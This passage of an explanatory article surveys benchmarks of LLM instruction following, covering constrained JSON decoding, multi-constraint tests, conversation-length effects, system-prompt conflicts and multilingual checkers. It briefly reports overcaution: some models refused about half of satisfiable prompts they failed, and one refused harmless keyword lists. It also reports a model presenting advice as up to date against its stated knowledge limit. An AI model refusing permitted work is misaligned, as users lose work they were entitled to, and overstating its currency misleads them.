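Some of the mismatches are less serious. A model gets no credit for writing "United States" where the answer key has "American", or for giving a correct list in a different order. Singh and colleagues also calculate a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 46.4 percent on meetings by that score, about twice its value accuracy. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate what they can do. The ranking includes Singh and colleagues'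 product, Interfaze-Beta, in sixth place.

*STAGE* (2026) uses a check that takes less work than writing an answer key, for JSON drawn from a report that contains a table. A program searches the table for each value in the JSON, ignoring differences in punctuation and case. This catches many invented values, but it would miss a real figure copied from the wrong row.

### How a decoder enforces a schema

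Developers can also prevent many errors of form by using constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens that a model may write. The early decoders that forced particular words into a text made sure something appeared. A schema decoder instead blocks whatever would break the format. For the restaurant booking, it works like this:

1. Software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the text.
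2. As the model writes, the software keeps track of its place in the grammar. After `{"name": "Ana Ruiz", "guests": `, the grammar requires a whole number of at least 1.
3. The software works out which tokens in the model's vocabulary could come next. "4" and "5" are allowed, but "four" is not. The resulting list is called a mask.
4. The model assigns a probability to every token as usual, and the decoder sets the probability of each blocked token to zero.
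5. The decoder chooses from the remaining tokens, adds its choice to the text and returns to step 2. It blocks the token that ends the response until the object is complete.

The mask rules out "four" but allows both 4 and 5, so choosing the right number is still up to the model.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, found that these extra steps can slow a model down or speed it up. On schemas for calling software functions, Llama 3.1 8B took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30.3 with a decoding program called Outlines, and 6.4 with another called Guidance. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema. Guidance can add text without running the model for each token where the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a required field name.

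### What is left to test when the form is guaranteed

The guarantee holds only if the decoder understands the whole schema. Geng and colleagues therefore tested the decoding software instead of the model. They collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software projects, and ran six decoding systems on most of them. They define three measures:

- Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the system accepts without an error.
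- Empirical coverage is the share for which the output in the experiment fits the schema.
- The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage.

If a system accepts 80 of 100 schemas and produces valid output for 72 of the 80, its declared coverage is 80 percent, its empirical coverage is 72 percent and its compliance rate is 90 percent. A developer who can rewrite a rejected schema may care most about the compliance rate, because an error message is easier to deal with than invalid output that goes unnoticed.

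The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst. OpenAI's and Google's systems had the lowest empirical coverage on all but one collection, though their compliance rates were very high. They supported fewer features of JSON Schema but handled those reliably. Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six of eight collections. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, and the results date from January 2025, so they are a weak basis for choosing a system now.

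A decoder can achieve perfect compliance without having translated the schema correctly. For example, a decoder that allowed only bookings for two people would always produce valid output but be useless to Ana Ruiz. Geng and colleagues call an exact translation "true coverage" and note that it is hard to measure because a schema can allow infinitely many objects.

JSON Schema also can't express some rules. For example, one of Verma's Pydantic checks tested whether a stated count matched the number of items in a list. Software still has to check such rules after the model has finished.

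Output can also fail to parse because the model reaches its length limit halfway through an object. Every token so far may be legal, but the closing brace is missing. Singh and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens. They also ran three models on the 115 meetings twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it as well.

| Model | Fits schema, prompt only | Fits schema, enforced | Value accuracy, prompt only | Value accuracy, enforced |
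|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 95.6 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3 | 86.9 | 19.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

None of the models reached 100 percent under enforcement, and GPT-5.4 did worse. Some of these failures could be due to cut-off responses, and others to gaps in the providers' support for JSON Schema.

Enforcing the schema seems to have had little effect on how accurate the values were. A response that breaks the schema scores zero, so a model's value accuracy rises when more of its responses fit. Dividing value accuracy by the share of responses that fit gives the accuracy of those responses alone. With enforcement, this figure went from 27.6 to 28.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 24.6 to 24.4 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and from 20.7 to 21.4 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash's value accuracy rose by 3.3 points mostly because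 more of its responses fit the schema.

A strict schema can also leave a model without an obvious right value. In Verma's experiment, identifiers had to start with a lowercase letter, and a GPT-5.6 model named a building "888_7th_avenue" after its address. A constrained decoder would have blocked the first 8. The model could then have written "building_888_7th_avenue" or some other valid name, and the task didn't specify which. If two records used different names for the same building, both would fit the schema, but a program might not connect them.

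### Does forcing a format harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) raised the concern that a model might reason worse when it has to write in a fixed format. It compared a provider's JSON mode, ordinary formatting instructions, and a two-step method in which the model answered freely and then converted its answer to the format. The two-step method scored almost the same as unrestricted answers. The paper concluded that strict formats may hurt tasks that need reasoning but help with classification, where a model chooses from a fixed set of answers. For example, JSON mode considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on DDXPlus, a test of medical diagnosis.

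Critics blamed the paper's prompts for the losses. A format can make a model's answers worse by changing the order in which it works. One schema from Singh and colleagues is for judging whether two film directors have the same nationality. It lists the true-or-false answer before a field called "reasoning", so a model that fills in the fields in order commits to an answer before explaining it. Moving the "reasoning" field above the answer would fix this while keeping the output in JSON.

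The decoder itself could also make the output worse. A mask checks only whether the next token is legal, and a legal token may lead to a text to which the model would otherwise assign low probability. Singh and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which simple masking led models to produce valid but worse output.

Newer experiments give less reason for concern. Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4 percent, even on GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose answers need little structure. The meeting results also show no clear loss, but they are weaker evidence here because finding a value in a transcript takes less reasoning than solving a math problem.

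The results are easier to reconcile if a schema's effect depends on whether the model can reason before it fills in the fields. The two-step method allowed this in 2024 and did almost no harm. Current reasoning models can also reason first, so a schema that applies only to the answer should do little harm. A developer can test this by running the same prompts with and without the schema and comparing the answers rather than the share that parse.

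## What happens when several constraints must hold at once?

Someone who asks for a business email may set a length, a greeting, three facts to include and a closing line. An email that breaks any one of these constraints may be unusable. Most prompts in IFEval and IFBench have only one or two constraints, so a high score on either is weak evidence that a model can follow a longer list.

### Four ways to combine constraints

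Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced ComplexBench, a test of 1,150 prompts that combine constraints in different ways. These examples are adapted from the paper:

| Structure | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| And | Every constraint applies to the same response | Summarize this news story in bullet points, within 100 words. |
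| Chain | The response completes several tasks in order | Introduce the *Mona Lisa*. First give its year, then describe how it came to be painted, then summarize its influence. |
| Selection | A condition decides which constraints apply | Describe this painting. If it shows an animal, write in English. Otherwise, write in Chinese. |
| Nested | One structure contains another | Is this customer's comment positive? If so, write a thank-you note. If not, find the reason. If the reason is the product, offer a refund. Otherwise, apologize in one sentence. |

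IFEval and IFBench mostly join constraints with "and". Wen and colleagues examined 600 prompts from a large chat service, half of them from businesses, and found that the business prompts included conditions and nested structures that ordinary users' prompts rarely had.

Code can check a conditional instruction if the test's author already knows which branch applies. For example, if an instruction requires a response in Chinese when a painting shows no animal, the author can store "Chinese" as the required language for the *Mona Lisa*, and the checker only has to identify the language of the response. Code can also evaluate some conditions itself, such as "if the story below has more than 500 words". It can't decide whether a comment is positive, so a person has to label each comment in advance or a model judge has to read it.

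A condition with two branches also gives a model an even chance of guessing right. In the first version of ComplexBench, the right branch came first about 70 percent of the time, which would have rewarded a model that always took the first branch. Wen and colleagues rewrote conditions so that the right branch was equally likely to appear in each position. They also grouped prompts that differ only in the condition and counted how often a model got the whole group right.

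### Scoring a step that depends on a failed one

Suppose the painting prompt asks for two paragraphs if the response is in Chinese, and a model writes two paragraphs in English. The paragraph count is right, but the model took the wrong branch. ComplexBench gives no credit for the count. If r is 1 for a satisfied requirement and 0 for a failed one, the adjusted result for requirement q is

r′(q) = r(q) × the product of r(p) for every requirement p on which q depends

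Here r is 0 for the language constraint and 1 for the paragraph constraint, so the adjusted result for the paragraph constraint is 1 × 0 = 0. The response scores 0 out of 2 instead of 1. Prompt-level accuracy doesn't need this adjustment, since one failed constraint already fails the prompt.

When people compared pairs of responses, ComplexBench's scores agreed with them 61.4 percent of the time with the adjustment and 57.4 percent without it. But the adjustment can be too harsh on a chain of tasks, because ComplexBench treats every task as dependent on the one before. A model that gave the wrong year for the *Mona Lisa* would lose credit for a good account of the painting's influence. It would be fairer to apply the adjustment only when a later step uses the result of an earlier one, as when a model has to translate a poem and then count the lines of its translation.

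### How test makers avoid impossible combinations

The more constraints a prompt has, the more likely it is that two of them conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues kept a dictionary of conflicting constraints for their training prompts, which had up to six constraints each. For IFBench itself, they relied on human annotators.

A list of conflicting pairs misses conflicts that depend on the numbers. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested models on 1 to 12 constraints at a time and wrote a program to find such conflicts. For example, it rejects these combinations:

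- exactly 50 words, in six sentences of at least ten words each, which would take 60 words
- three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, in a text whose five sentences must spell out a five-letter word
- a ban on a letter that one of the required words contains

The program rejected about 32 percent of combinations of four constraints and 98 percent of combinations of twelve. The twelve-constraint prompts therefore use unusual combinations of constraints that happen to be compatible.

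Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts that no response could satisfy, so a pass on any of them would have exposed a faulty checker. No response passed, but this doesn't rule out other faults. One constraint required a certain number of code blocks, and 82.4 percent of the responses that passed it contained empty blocks.

For ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues first marked six constraints that can't be combined with any other, such as one that requires a fixed answer and no explanation. To find conflicts that nobody had listed, they had the model that generated each task, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, attempt it eight times, and they kept the task only if the model passed at least once.

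This filter removes difficult tasks as well as impossible ones. If a model has a probability p of passing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the task survives with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸

A task that the model passes half the time almost always survives. A task it passes 10 percent of the time survives in 57 percent of cases, and one it passes 1 percent of the time survives in only 8 percent.

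About 65 percent of the remaining tasks had a single constraint. To get a more even mix, the researchers limited how many tasks could use each type of constraint and favored tasks with more constraints. They also removed some unsuitable tasks. These steps reduced the sample from 2,243 tasks to 1,245 and the share with a single constraint to 46 percent. The overall score depends on this mix because models do much worse on tasks with more constraints.

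The test was still hard after filtering. Of the 1,168 tasks that the researchers analyzed more closely, 36 percent were solved by none of the 14 models compared.

### ComplexIF with one, two and three constraints

Each code-checked task in ComplexIF is a conversation with four to ten user messages. The user states the first constraint at the start and any others later, and the checkers test only the model's final response. Conversation length made no detectable difference within this range.

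Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, satisfying every constraint in 48.4 percent of tasks. These are the averages for all 14 models:

| Constraints in the task | Tasks | Tasks with every constraint satisfied | Individual constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 20.5% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 215 | 12.5% | 37.6% |

Most models' pass rate on tasks with three constraints was about a third of their rate on tasks with one. For the two Gemini models, it was about half. The models were no worse at following each constraint when a task had more of them, but they had more chances to miss one.

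When all constraints must hold, one small error can fail the whole task. In one task, a poem had to explain every quoted phrase, and each sentence had to begin with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 explained the phrases and linked most of the sentences correctly, but it followed a sentence ending in "sea" with one beginning "Sea-light". The checker treats "Sea-light" as one word, so the response failed. A checker that split words at hyphens would have accepted that link.

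### Do the pass rates multiply?

If a model satisfies each constraint with probability q, and its failures are independent, it will satisfy k constraints at once with probability qᵏ. If the constraints differ in difficulty, the combined probability is the product of their individual probabilities. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gives GPT-4o's success rates on single constraints, including 98 percent for required keywords, 95 percent for forbidden keywords, 88 percent for bullet points, 87 percent for the number of paragraphs and 73 percent for the number of sentences. If failures were independent, GPT-4o would satisfy all five in one prompt 52 percent of the time.

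In ComplexIF, multiplying the average single-constraint rate of 33.4 percent predicts that models will pass 11.2 percent of two-constraint tasks and 3.7 percent of three-constraint tasks. The actual rates are much higher. More careful predictions, calculated from the paper's results for each model, explain part of the difference:

| Method | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the average single-constraint rate | 11.2% | 3.7% |
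| Multiply each model's own single-constraint rate, then average the models | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Multiply each model's rate per constraint in tasks of the same size, then average the models | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Actual pass rate | 20.5% | 12.5% |

The simplest prediction is too low partly because it averages the pass rates of strong and weak models before multiplying. Suppose one model satisfies 60 percent of constraints and another 10 percent. Their average is 35 percent, so the prediction for two constraints is 12 percent. But the models would pass 36 and 1 percent of two-constraint tasks, an average of 18.5 percent. In ComplexIF, allowing for this raises the prediction by only about one percentage point.

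For two constraints, more of the gap arises because the individual constraints in those tasks were easier for the models. The filter is a likely reason, since a hard constraint is less likely to pass it when the generating model must also satisfy another one. The constraints that can't be combined with others may also lower the single-constraint rate, because they appear only in single-constraint tasks.

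The remaining gap, about three points for two constraints and six for three, means that failures tend to occur together. Xu and colleagues made a similar calculation and suggest that some tasks make every constraint in them hard to satisfy. An empty response also fails every constraint. The filter probably contributes too, because it removes tasks whose constraints the generating model could satisfy separately but not together in any of eight attempts. ComplexIF therefore can't show how often constraints interfere with each other in ordinary prompts.

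### Up to twelve different constraints

Vasileva gave 15 models up to twelve constraints at once, drawn from 36 types. With eight constraints, models satisfied 40.7 percent of the individual constraints but passed only 5.7 percent of the prompts. GPT-5.5 did best and first fell below a 50 percent pass rate at seven constraints. Twelve of the models fell below 50 percent at three or fewer.

In Vasileva's test, unlike in ComplexIF, models also got worse at individual constraints as prompts included more of them. GPT-5.5 satisfied 98.4 percent of constraints when each prompt had one, 80.2 percent when it had eight and 53.0 percent when it had twelve. ComplexIF may have missed this effect because it stops at three constraints per prompt, a level at which GPT-5.5 still satisfied 92.9 percent in Vasileva's test.

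Some of the decline comes from the test's output limit, which counts reasoning tokens. The limit was 4,096 tokens for most models. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit was raised to 16,384. Some models also refused to answer. Among prompts whose constraints could all be met, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of those they failed.

Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. The strongest links were between constraints that depend on the same feature. For example, the correlation was 0.50 between requiring the first letters of the sentences to spell a word and requiring a set number of sentences. A response with too many sentences breaks both constraints.

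But even weak links between constraints can matter when a prompt has many of them, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. Multiplying each model's own rate at eight constraints and averaging the results predicts a pass rate of about 1.5 percent, but the actual rate is 5.7 percent. Differences in difficulty between prompts probably also explain some of this gap.

Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a pass if any attempt satisfied every constraint. The models tended to fail the same prompts again, so the gain was about two-fifths of what independent attempts would produce. Asking a model to plan before writing didn't reliably help, but asking it to check and correct its response helped two of the three models tested.

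### Hundreds or thousands of keywords

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested much longer lists by using only one kind of constraint. In their test, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, such as "accountability". A program searches the report for each word. To stop models from copying the list, the researchers reran any attempt that contained a run of ten or more single words separated by commas.

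When given a list of 500 words to include, the best of 20 models included 68 percent of them. Some reasoning models were nearly perfect on lists of up to 150 words or more and then declined, while weaker models declined almost from the start. Most errors were missing words, but models sometimes wrote a related form, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability". With 150 to 200 words on the list, models were more likely to miss those near the end. This difference shrank on the longest lists, where models missed words throughout.

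Newer models do far better. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, reran IFScale in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. Current models included all 500 words, so Arize tried longer lists. GPT-5.5 included about 99 percent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to miss words at around 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000.

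On the longest lists, models often failed in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that it couldn't fit thousands of terms into a coherent report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many lists, apparently because some combinations of words triggered a safety filter, so Arize had to remove words that looked dangerous.

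These scores measure the share of required words that a model included, so they look much better than all-or-nothing scores would. A model with an independent 99 percent chance of including each of 500 words would include all of them less than 1 percent of the time. But the scoring method alone can't explain why GPT-5.5 can include all 500 words yet fails most prompts with a dozen mixed constraints.

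Keywords are also easier to combine. Once a model has written a required word, nothing it writes later can break that rule, but every new sentence can break a rule on the number of sentences. In Vasileva's test, each added constraint reduced success, relative to its starting level, about twice as fast for rules about length and structure as for rules about particular words and letters. So even if a model can include 200 keywords, a developer can't assume it will follow 200 mixed rules.

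## Do constraints hold across a conversation and from the system prompt?

Each turn of a chatbot conversation consists of a user message and the model's reply. The model receives the whole conversation every time it replies, so a rule from the first message is normally still in its input, but further back with each turn. Companies that build products on a model can also set rules in the system prompt, which is text that comes before the first user message and applies throughout the conversation.

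### How the scoring rules change the result

Anyone who writes a test with several turns has to decide whether a constraint persists after the turn that introduces it, whether a later constraint can replace it, and which replies to score. Suppose a user is working on a party invitation:

1. The user asks for an invitation with no commas, and the model's reply has none.
2. The user asks the model to add the address and stay under 50 words. The reply has 45 words and one comma.
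3. The user asks it to add parking directions and stay under 80 words. The reply has 70 words and no commas.

| Rule for constraints | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Score if every reply counts | Score if only the last counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each applies to one reply | Pass | Pass | Pass | 100% | 100% |
| Each persists until a new one replaces it | Pass | Fail | Pass | 67% | 100% |
| Each persists and nothing replaces it | Pass | Fail | Fail | 33% | 0% |

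The second rule is probably closest to what the user meant. The third fails the last reply for exceeding a limit that the user has just raised. Scoring only the last reply makes sense if the user wants a finished invitation and doesn't care about the drafts. In customer service, where people act on every reply, the comma in the second reply would matter.

The wording of a constraint can also make it unclear whether it applies to later turns. "Use no commas in your response" may cover only the next response, while "in all your responses" clearly covers later ones too. A model that uses commas again after one turn under the first wording may be following a different reading from the one the test's author intended.

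### Three turns in Multi-IF

In *Multi-IF*, He, Jin and colleagues (2024) extended IFEval's prompts to three turns and translated many of them into seven other languages. The first turn is an IFEval prompt. For each later turn, they drew another constraint type at random and had a language model write it as a user message. They also used the model to look for conflicts between turns, such as a request for a short summary followed by a minimum of 800 words, and human reviewers removed the conflicting conversations.

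Constraints accumulate, so the third reply has to satisfy those from all three turns. The reported figure averages four scores: strict and loose accuracy for individual constraints, and strict and loose accuracy for whole conversations up to that turn. These are some of the English results:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 90.7 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| o1-preview | 85.6 | 83.4 | 77.3 |
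| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 78.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.1 | 76.4 | 67.2 |

Scores would fall somewhat even if models forgot nothing, as with several constraints in one prompt. If each turn added one constraint and a model satisfied each independently 90 percent of the time, the reported average would fall from 90 to about 81 percent by the third turn. That 9-point drop is slightly larger than o1-preview's and about half of GPT-4o's. *When Instructions Multiply* also found that adding instructions turn by turn lowered performance in much the same way as putting them all in one prompt.

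He et al. measured forgetting more directly by counting the constraints that a model satisfied in one turn and broke in the next. Stronger models generally forgot less. Forgetting was usually more common between the first and second turns than between the second and third, so the results don't suggest that it gets steadily worse as a conversation grows. The two models that reason before answering, o1-preview and o1-mini, later satisfied about 25 percent of the constraints they had broken, the highest rate in the test. Since most broken constraints stayed broken, many failures probably involved constraints that the model had trouble with in any turn.

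People don't follow every instruction either. *MMMT-IF* (2024) uses code to check instructions scattered through conversations about images. The people who wrote its reference answers followed an average of 94 percent of the instructions given up to that point in the conversation.

### Rewriting an earlier answer in IFBench

IFBench also has a multi-turn setting, in which the user makes a request without any constraint, an assistant answers, and the user then asks for a rewrite that satisfies a constraint. The checker runs only on the rewrite, so this setting doesn't test whether constraints persist.

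Rewriting an existing response to satisfy a constraint can be easier than satisfying the constraint from the start. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single prompts, then tested it on both single prompts and rewrites. On IFBench's constraints it scored 45.9 with single prompts and 71.7 with rewrites, perhaps because it already had a text and only needed to change its form. On IFEval's constraints it scored slightly lower with rewrites, 85.2 compared with 89.1. Training on a mixture of both kinds raised the IFBench scores to 54.8 with single prompts and 72.9 with rewrites.

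### Does compliance fall as conversations grow?

Xu and colleagues found no sign in ComplexIF that models do worse in longer conversations. Between four and ten user turns, the share of models that solved a task rose by 0.53 points per turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the trend could easily be chance. These figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 2 points over the whole range. Models also satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply.

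Two tests with longer conversations did find a decline. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models answer 50 questions in a row, of the kind one person might ask during a day. The constraints, such as "Don't use any pronouns", came from real chats, and a model judge scored every reply. A reply passed if it satisfied every constraint in force at that turn.

| How the user gives constraints | Average drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
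|---|---|
| One in the first turn | 26% |
| Three in the first turn | 38% |
| One in the first turn and two more at intervals | 63% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% |

The 63 percent drop is partly due to the rise from one constraint to three. But models also did worse with three constraints when the user added them one at a time than when all three were there from the start.

The judge wrongly failed 11.5 percent of replies written to comply with a constraint. This lowers the scores, but it doesn't explain why they fall over time, because the judge reads each reply separately.

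In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested four older models on one instruction at a time. They put the instruction in the first message, filled the conversation with stored questions and answers, and scored only the last reply. Gemma 2 27B followed style rules, such as "Respond using bullet points", in 67.7 percent of cases at 10 turns and 41.5 percent at 50. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) cites similar evidence from MT-Eval, a 2024 test in which models did worse when the relevant text was further back in the conversation.

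### What could explain the different results?

Part of SEQUOR counts against the possible explanation that ten turns are too few for models to lose track of a constraint. When the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level at each replacement, even at turn 41, so it must have fallen in the few turns between replacements. A long conversation also didn't stop models from following a new constraint.

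Some of the decline on SEQUOR may come from missing text. When a conversation grew too long for a model's input, Canaverde and colleagues kept only the more recent part, which might not include the constraint. Missing text can't explain the decline when constraints were randomly added and replaced, because every constraint then in force came from the last 15 turns.

The earlier replies seem to matter more. Robinette and colleagues edited the stored replies so that all of them followed the instruction or all of them broke it. These are the percentages of final replies that followed style rules:

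| Model | Earlier replies | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | All follow the rule | 90.8 | 91.5 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Unedited | 44.6 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | All break the rule | 61.5 | 37.7 | 21.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | All follow the rule | 80.8 | 66.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Unedited | 67.7 | 63.1 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | All break the rule | 63.1 | 55.4 | 34.6 |

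When earlier replies in the conversation had followed the instruction, Llama 3 70B did almost as well at 50 turns as at 10. Some of this was imitation, because the model still followed the style rules 57.7 percent of the time at 50 turns when the instruction was removed and the compliant replies were kept. Gemma 2 27B declined even after compliant replies, so conversation length probably has some effect of its own.

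This could reconcile ComplexIF with SEQUOR. In ComplexIF, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies, and the tested model writes only the last one. In one conversation shown by Xu and colleagues, the earlier replies follow the rules and the last message asks for another revision of the same poem, so a model can meet many of the requirements by keeping the poem's existing form. In SEQUOR, the tested model writes every reply and gets a new question each time, so it can copy its own mistake into the next reply. Rerunning ComplexIF with each model's own earlier replies would test this explanation.

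A single noncompliant reply can greatly reduce later compliance. Robinette and colleagues inserted one five turns before the end of an otherwise compliant conversation and let the model write the replies after it. In 50-turn conversations, Gemma 2 27B then followed style rules in only 1.5 percent of its final replies, while Llama 3 70B followed them in 85.4 percent. Repeating the instruction after each detected violation raised Gemma's rate to 87.7 percent. A developer whose rules code can check could use the same checkers to trigger reminders during real conversations.

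The type of constraint also affects how much of a decline a test can detect. With unedited replies, Gemma 2 27B's compliance with security and alignment rules fell only from 72.0 percent at 10 turns to 68.7 percent at 50. But most of these rules ban particular words or letters, such as "q", that many replies wouldn't contain anyway. Even with no instruction, the model satisfied them 62.7 percent of the time at 50 turns.

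ComplexIF has a different limitation. Its constraints are so hard that models satisfied only 37.5 percent of them, which makes forgetting harder to detect. If a model forgot one constraint in ten, a pass rate of 95 percent would fall by 9.5 points, but a pass rate of 37.5 percent would fall by less than 4.

Model age may explain part of the difference, since the Gemma and Llama models in Robinette and colleagues' test date from 2024 and newer models may hold to constraints better. It can't explain all of it, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a 2026 model and the best in SEQUOR, still lost up to 12 percent when the user gave a single constraint and 40 percent when the user added more over time.

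### Rules in the system prompt

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on 500 system prompts, each followed by five user messages. The system prompts were based on real ones, which often set rules on role, tone or permitted actions. A model judged the responses using checklists written by people. When GPT-4o was the judge, it agreed with human judges more than 94 percent of the time.

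Each model received three scores. GPT-4o satisfied 87.1 percent of the individual constraints, and 76.4 percent of its replies satisfied every relevant constraint. The third score, stability, is the number of fully compliant replies in a row from the start of the conversation, divided by five. GPT-4o scored 54.4 percent, an average of about 2.7 replies.

GPT-4o's low stability score doesn't by itself show that the model drifted away from the system prompt. If its failures were independent, its 76.4 percent pass rate per reply would give an even lower stability score, 47.9 percent, so the failures were probably concentrated in certain conversations.

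The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), from a company that helped build SysBench, found that models generally had more trouble with rules on actions and style than with rules on role and format.

### When the user contradicts the system prompt

Suppose a system prompt limits every reply to fewer than 50 words, and the user asks for a story of at least 200. No reply can satisfy both, so the test's author has to decide in advance which instruction takes priority. If the system prompt does, the checker tests only whether the reply has fewer than 50 words.

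A second checker for the user's instruction shows which instruction the reply followed, if either. A 45-word reply follows the system prompt, a 210-word reply follows the user, and a 120-word reply follows neither. The 45-word reply could be a very short story, a polite refusal or nonsense, and the checkers would score all three the same. The test should also include a user message that doesn't conflict with the system prompt, because a model that exceeds 50 words there too may have trouble controlling length rather than prioritizing the system prompt.

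In SysBench, 549 of the 2,500 user messages conflict with the system prompt, and the model is supposed to refuse or ignore the conflicting part. These are the percentages of replies that satisfied every relevant system constraint:

| Model | No conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75.8 | 68.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48.3 | 28.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.9 | 47.7 |

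Most of these models did worse with conflicts, but the two columns use different messages, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the messages. GPT-3.5's higher score with conflicts doesn't necessarily mean that it gave the system prompt more weight, since refusing can be easier than writing an answer that meets several constraints. According to Xu and colleagues, IHEval, a 2025 test, specifically measures whether models prioritize system instructions in such conflicts.

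Code can check only some of these cases. One SysBench system prompt makes the model a calculator and requires every reply to start with "Beep-beep". A program can check for that opening even after a user tells the model to drop it. But checking whether the model has stayed in its role when a user asks for something else requires reading the reply.

A newer example comes from the part of ComplexIF that includes system prompts. The system prompt describes a social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023, and instructs the model to acknowledge this limit if asked about later trends. It also requires an emoji in each suggested post. When the user asked in the fifth turn what was popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented its advice as fully up to date. A program confirmed that the reply contained an emoji, but a model judge was needed to detect that the reply had ignored the adviser's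 knowledge limit.

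## What changes when the tests move to other languages and scripts?

Google's researchers wrote IFEval's checkers for English, and many of the checkers rely on features of English writing. Translating only the prompts can produce a test that fails good responses and passes bad ones.

### Where English checkers go wrong

| Feature of the language | Example | Result with an English checker |
|---|---|---|
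| No upper and lower case, as in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese | A Hindi answer to a prompt that requires all capitals | Always fails, because Hindi has no capitals |
| No spaces between words, as in Chinese, Japanese and Thai | 私は学生です, Japanese for "I am a student" | Counts as one word |
| Other marks at the end of a sentence | Hindi sentences that end in "।" | Five sentences can count as one |
| One visible letter made of several code points | Spanish "ñ" stored as an "n" and a separate tilde | A search for the usual "ñ" finds nothing |
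| Words that change form | Finnish "katu" (street) becomes "kadulla" (on the street) | A search for "katu" finds nothing |
| Other commas | Chinese "，" and Arabic "،" | A ban on commas passes any number of them |

A code point is the number that a computer stores for a character or part of one. Software can convert an "ñ" stored as two code points into the usual single one, but most Hindi combinations of a consonant and a vowel sign have no single-code-point form. For example, "कि" looks like one letter but has two code points, so a character limit can count it as one or two.

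Vowel signs also distort word counts. Python's usual rule for finding words doesn't treat these signs as letters, so it splits हिन्दी, the word "Hindi", into three words. The same rule counts the whole Japanese sentence in the table as one word.

An exact search for a word misses its other forms, which causes opposite errors depending on the constraint. If a Finnish response contains only "kadulla", a form of "katu" (street), the search fails it when "katu" is required and passes it when "katu" is banned. In *IndicIFEval*, a test in 14 South Asian languages including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that models were good at avoiding given words but had trouble including them. The researchers suggest that models have difficulty producing the exact form of a word. A checker that didn't recognize other acceptable forms would exaggerate that difference.

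### What translation does to a prompt

Translation can also make a constraint impossible or remove it. Jayakumar and colleagues found several examples when they translated IFEval's prompts into Hindi by machine:

- One prompt requires both "mom" and "mother", and the translation used "माँ" for both.
- Another requires a closing question that ends in "help with?" and bans any words after "with". The Hindi question doesn't contain the word for "with" that the translated ban mentions.
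- A third asks for a summary in fewer than four sentences. The translation dropped the instruction and kept only the text to summarize.

To keep prompts and checkers consistent, the researchers first translated each keyword by itself and put it into the English prompt. They then translated the whole prompt and used a program to check that the keyword was still there. One native speaker per language then reviewed the results and still corrected 61 of 200 keyword translations in Sanskrit and 58 in Nepali, but only 5 in Urdu.

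*XIFBench* (2025), a test in six languages, found far fewer problems. It compared its requirements across languages, using translation back into English and GPT-4o, and found 0.29 percent inconsistent. But a comparison of meaning can accept a synonym that a keyword checker would reject, so the low rate doesn't show that code will score the translated prompts correctly.

### Dropping, replacing or rechecking a constraint

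The simplest fix is to drop constraints that don't suit the language. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) translated IFEval into Finnish to test a model limited to Finnish and English. It left out the 31 prompts that require some other language and kept 510.

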